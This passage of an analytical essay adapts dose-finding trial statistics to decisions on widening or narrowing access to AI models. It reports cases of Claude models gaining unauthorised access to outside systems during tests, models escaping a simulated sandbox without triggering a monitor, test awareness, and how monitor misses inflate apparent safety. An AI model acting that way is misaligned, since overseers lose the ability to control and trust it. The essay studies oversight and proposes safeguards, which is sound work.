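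With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the jump to 0.005 triggers the alarm after about 1,000 account-weeks on average, or five harm events. If the harm rate stays at 0.0005, a false alarm occurs about once every 660,000 account-weeks, which is a little over a year for a pilot with 10,000 accounts. The developer could use this alarm to decide when to narrow access, and the GLR, counted from the last major change, to decide when to widen it.

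Whether to discard old data on a harm depends on whether the change could affect that harm. A published bypass makes old results on deliberate misuse obsolete, but has little effect on how often an agent deletes the wrong file. A developer that keeps separate counts for misuse and accidents needs to reset only the misuse count after a bypass.

To account for gradual drift, the developer can discount old results a little each week. If each account-week loses 10% of its weight per week, a pilot with 200 accounts never has more than the equivalent of 2,000 full-weight account-weeks, however long it runs. Its GLR at φ = 0.001 then can't exceed 7.4, which is too low for a k1 of 8. A developer who expects fast drift therefore needs more accounts in the pilot.

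### Harm that takes months to appear

Late harm is a problem in cancer trials too. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 445 patients in 36 phase 1 trials, in which 57% of severe side effects came after the first cycle of treatment. Most trials count DLTs only during that cycle, but waiting for every patient to finish several cycles before treating the next cohort would make a trial very slow.

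Time-to-event designs give partial weight to patients still under observation. In the simplest version, a patient who has completed one-third of the observation period without a DLT counts as one-third of a patient without a DLT. A patient who has a DLT immediately counts in full. TITE-BOIN, the time-to-event version of BOIN, chooses the next dose using the number of DLTs and the total follow-up time. Investigators can still print its decisions as a table beforehand.

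Kojima gives an example with a three-month observation period and a target of 30%. Nine patients have received the current dose. Three have had DLTs, four have finished observation without one, and two are still being observed, one after two months and the other after one month. Those two count as 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 patient, so the evidence is equivalent to three DLTs in eight patients.

The same weights can go into Zhang's formula, although this combination is new. With three DLTs in eight patients, the GLR is 1/1.11. If the investigators counted all nine patients as finished, it would be 1/1.02. With k2 = 1.05, the trial moves to a lower dose in the first case but stays at the current dose in the second, so overlooking the incomplete follow-up would keep patients at a dose that the rule would otherwise reduce.

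For AI, the observation period may need to be much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only after discovering in August that its search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

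Suppose a developer allows 26 weeks for misuse to come to light and starts observing 400 new account-weeks each week. After ten weeks there are 4,000 account-weeks with no known harm, and the ordinary GLR at φ = 0.001 is 55. But on average these account-weeks have been observed for only 5.5 of the 26 weeks, so they count as about 846 fully observed ones, and the adjusted GLR is 2.3. At k1 = 8, the developer would have to wait 16 weeks before widening access, compared with six if harm always came to light immediately.

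These weights assume that harm is equally likely to surface in each week. An accurate weight would be the share of harm events that surface within the time elapsed since the account-week. If only a tenth of all misuse surfaces in the first 13 weeks, an account-week of that age should count as 0.1, not the 0.5 these weights give it. If half of all misuse never surfaces, no account-week should count for more than 0.5. Developers have little data on these delays, so the weights will be partly guesswork.

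Late discovery also makes it harder to decide which version an event should count against. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models had replaced by the time Anthropic found the incident. If a developer counts a late event only against the version that caused it, the event won't narrow access to the current version. In its September system card, Anthropic carried the evidence forward by raising its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of such disclosures, though it still released the new model.

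### Steps that a developer cannot reverse

An AI developer can switch off hosted access, but can't recall published weights or instructions that users have copied. A disclosed software vulnerability is a partial exception, because a patch can protect everyone who installs it.

The cost formula from earlier can account for this. In that example, wrongly widening access did $50 million of damage, rightly widening it brought $1 million of benefits, and the odds that the level was unsafe were 1 to 4. Suppose the $50 million comes from damage of $25 million a month over the two months the developer takes to notice the problem and narrow access. If some of the damage continues for another 58 months, L rises and so does k1.

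| Damage that continues after narrowing | L | k1 | Clean tests needed at φ = 0.001 | Highest m at which tests could suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 12.5 | 2,525 | 8% |
| 10% | $195 million | 49 | 3,885 | 2.1% |
| All | $1.5 billion | 375 | 5,924 | 0.27% |

A fully irreversible step needs a k1 30 times as high, but only 2.3 times as many clean tests, because the GLR grows exponentially with the number of tests. The limit on m, in the last column, is harder to meet. If there is even one chance in 300 that an unsafe system would behave perfectly in tests, test results alone can't justify the step. Publishing weights may bring larger benefits than hosted access, for example to researchers who want to study the model. If G were ten times as large, k1 would fall to 37.5, and m could be as high as 2.7%.

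No choice of k2 makes up for a k1 that was too low. k2 determines how quickly the developer narrows access, which helps only if narrowing prevents harm. For published weights, B, the benefit of narrowing access when the current level is unsafe, is close to zero. The formula for the narrowing threshold then gives a value close to zero too, so no amount of evidence of harm would make narrowing worthwhile. Even a rule that narrowed access after the first harm event would leave every existing copy in use.

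Releasing a model's weights also rules out the small first round that protects against a sudden jump in access, since one public copy is enough for everyone to have the model. A developer could first offer the model through a hosted service for a full observation period. But people with the weights can remove the safeguards, so a good record with safeguards on is evidence about a lower dose than the release would deliver. The tests relevant to releasing the weights are those run on the model without safeguards.

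Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. The first is that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most reversible threats arising from internal use.

### Evidence from outside the rule

Better calculations can't supply information that the tests don't contain. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides AI oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Applying Zhang's rule to tests falls under audits before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rely less on pre-release testing and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Repeated authorisation works like a k2 below 1, since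 access lapses unless the developer keeps justifying it.

Monitoring real use is the most direct remedy for unrepresentative tests and for drift, but it depends on detecting harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model's safeguards were off, and the 45% excludes the runs in which it refused, which were 64% of the total.

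A system looks safer when its monitor misses more harm events. If the monitor's miss rate rises from 15% to 45%, the recorded rate of harm falls by about a third even though the true rate is unchanged. The GLR then rises, and access may widen when it shouldn't. Developers can guard against this by planting known harm events in the monitored traffic and measuring how many the monitor catches.

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. After its own incident in July, AISI published a report, improved its sandboxing and monitoring, and followed up in October with an investigation of the model's behaviour (AISI, 2026). But incident reports usually give the number of harm events and not the number of uses, and calculating the GLR requires both.

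Even when both numbers are available, the result can depend on which total is used. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. At a target of one in 100,000, that gives a GLR of about 1/2, which is weak evidence against the system. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be overwhelming evidence for the system, but most of those transcripts came from settings where such an incident may have been impossible. All four incidents also occurred in one outside partner's tests because of a misconfiguration, so they aren't independent.

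Safety cases can combine test counts with other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's risk report has a similar structure, with numbered claims that each need their own support. For example, it argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Only the behavioural tests resemble the evidence in a GLR. One limitation the report lists is that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

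In a safety case for wider access, the test results would support the claim that the harm rate in tests is below φ. A separate argument would have to show that the tests reflect real use, and so that m is low. If that argument can support only an m of 10%, the developer can't claim a ratio above 10, however many tests it has run. Stating m would also help reviewers see what further work is worthwhile. Once the GLR is well above 1/m, realistic tests or a sample of real use would add more than another 10,000 tests of the same kind.

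Someone other than the developer should check that argument, but outside checks have so far been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's report for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. To judge m themselves, reviewers would need to see transcripts from both tests and real use.
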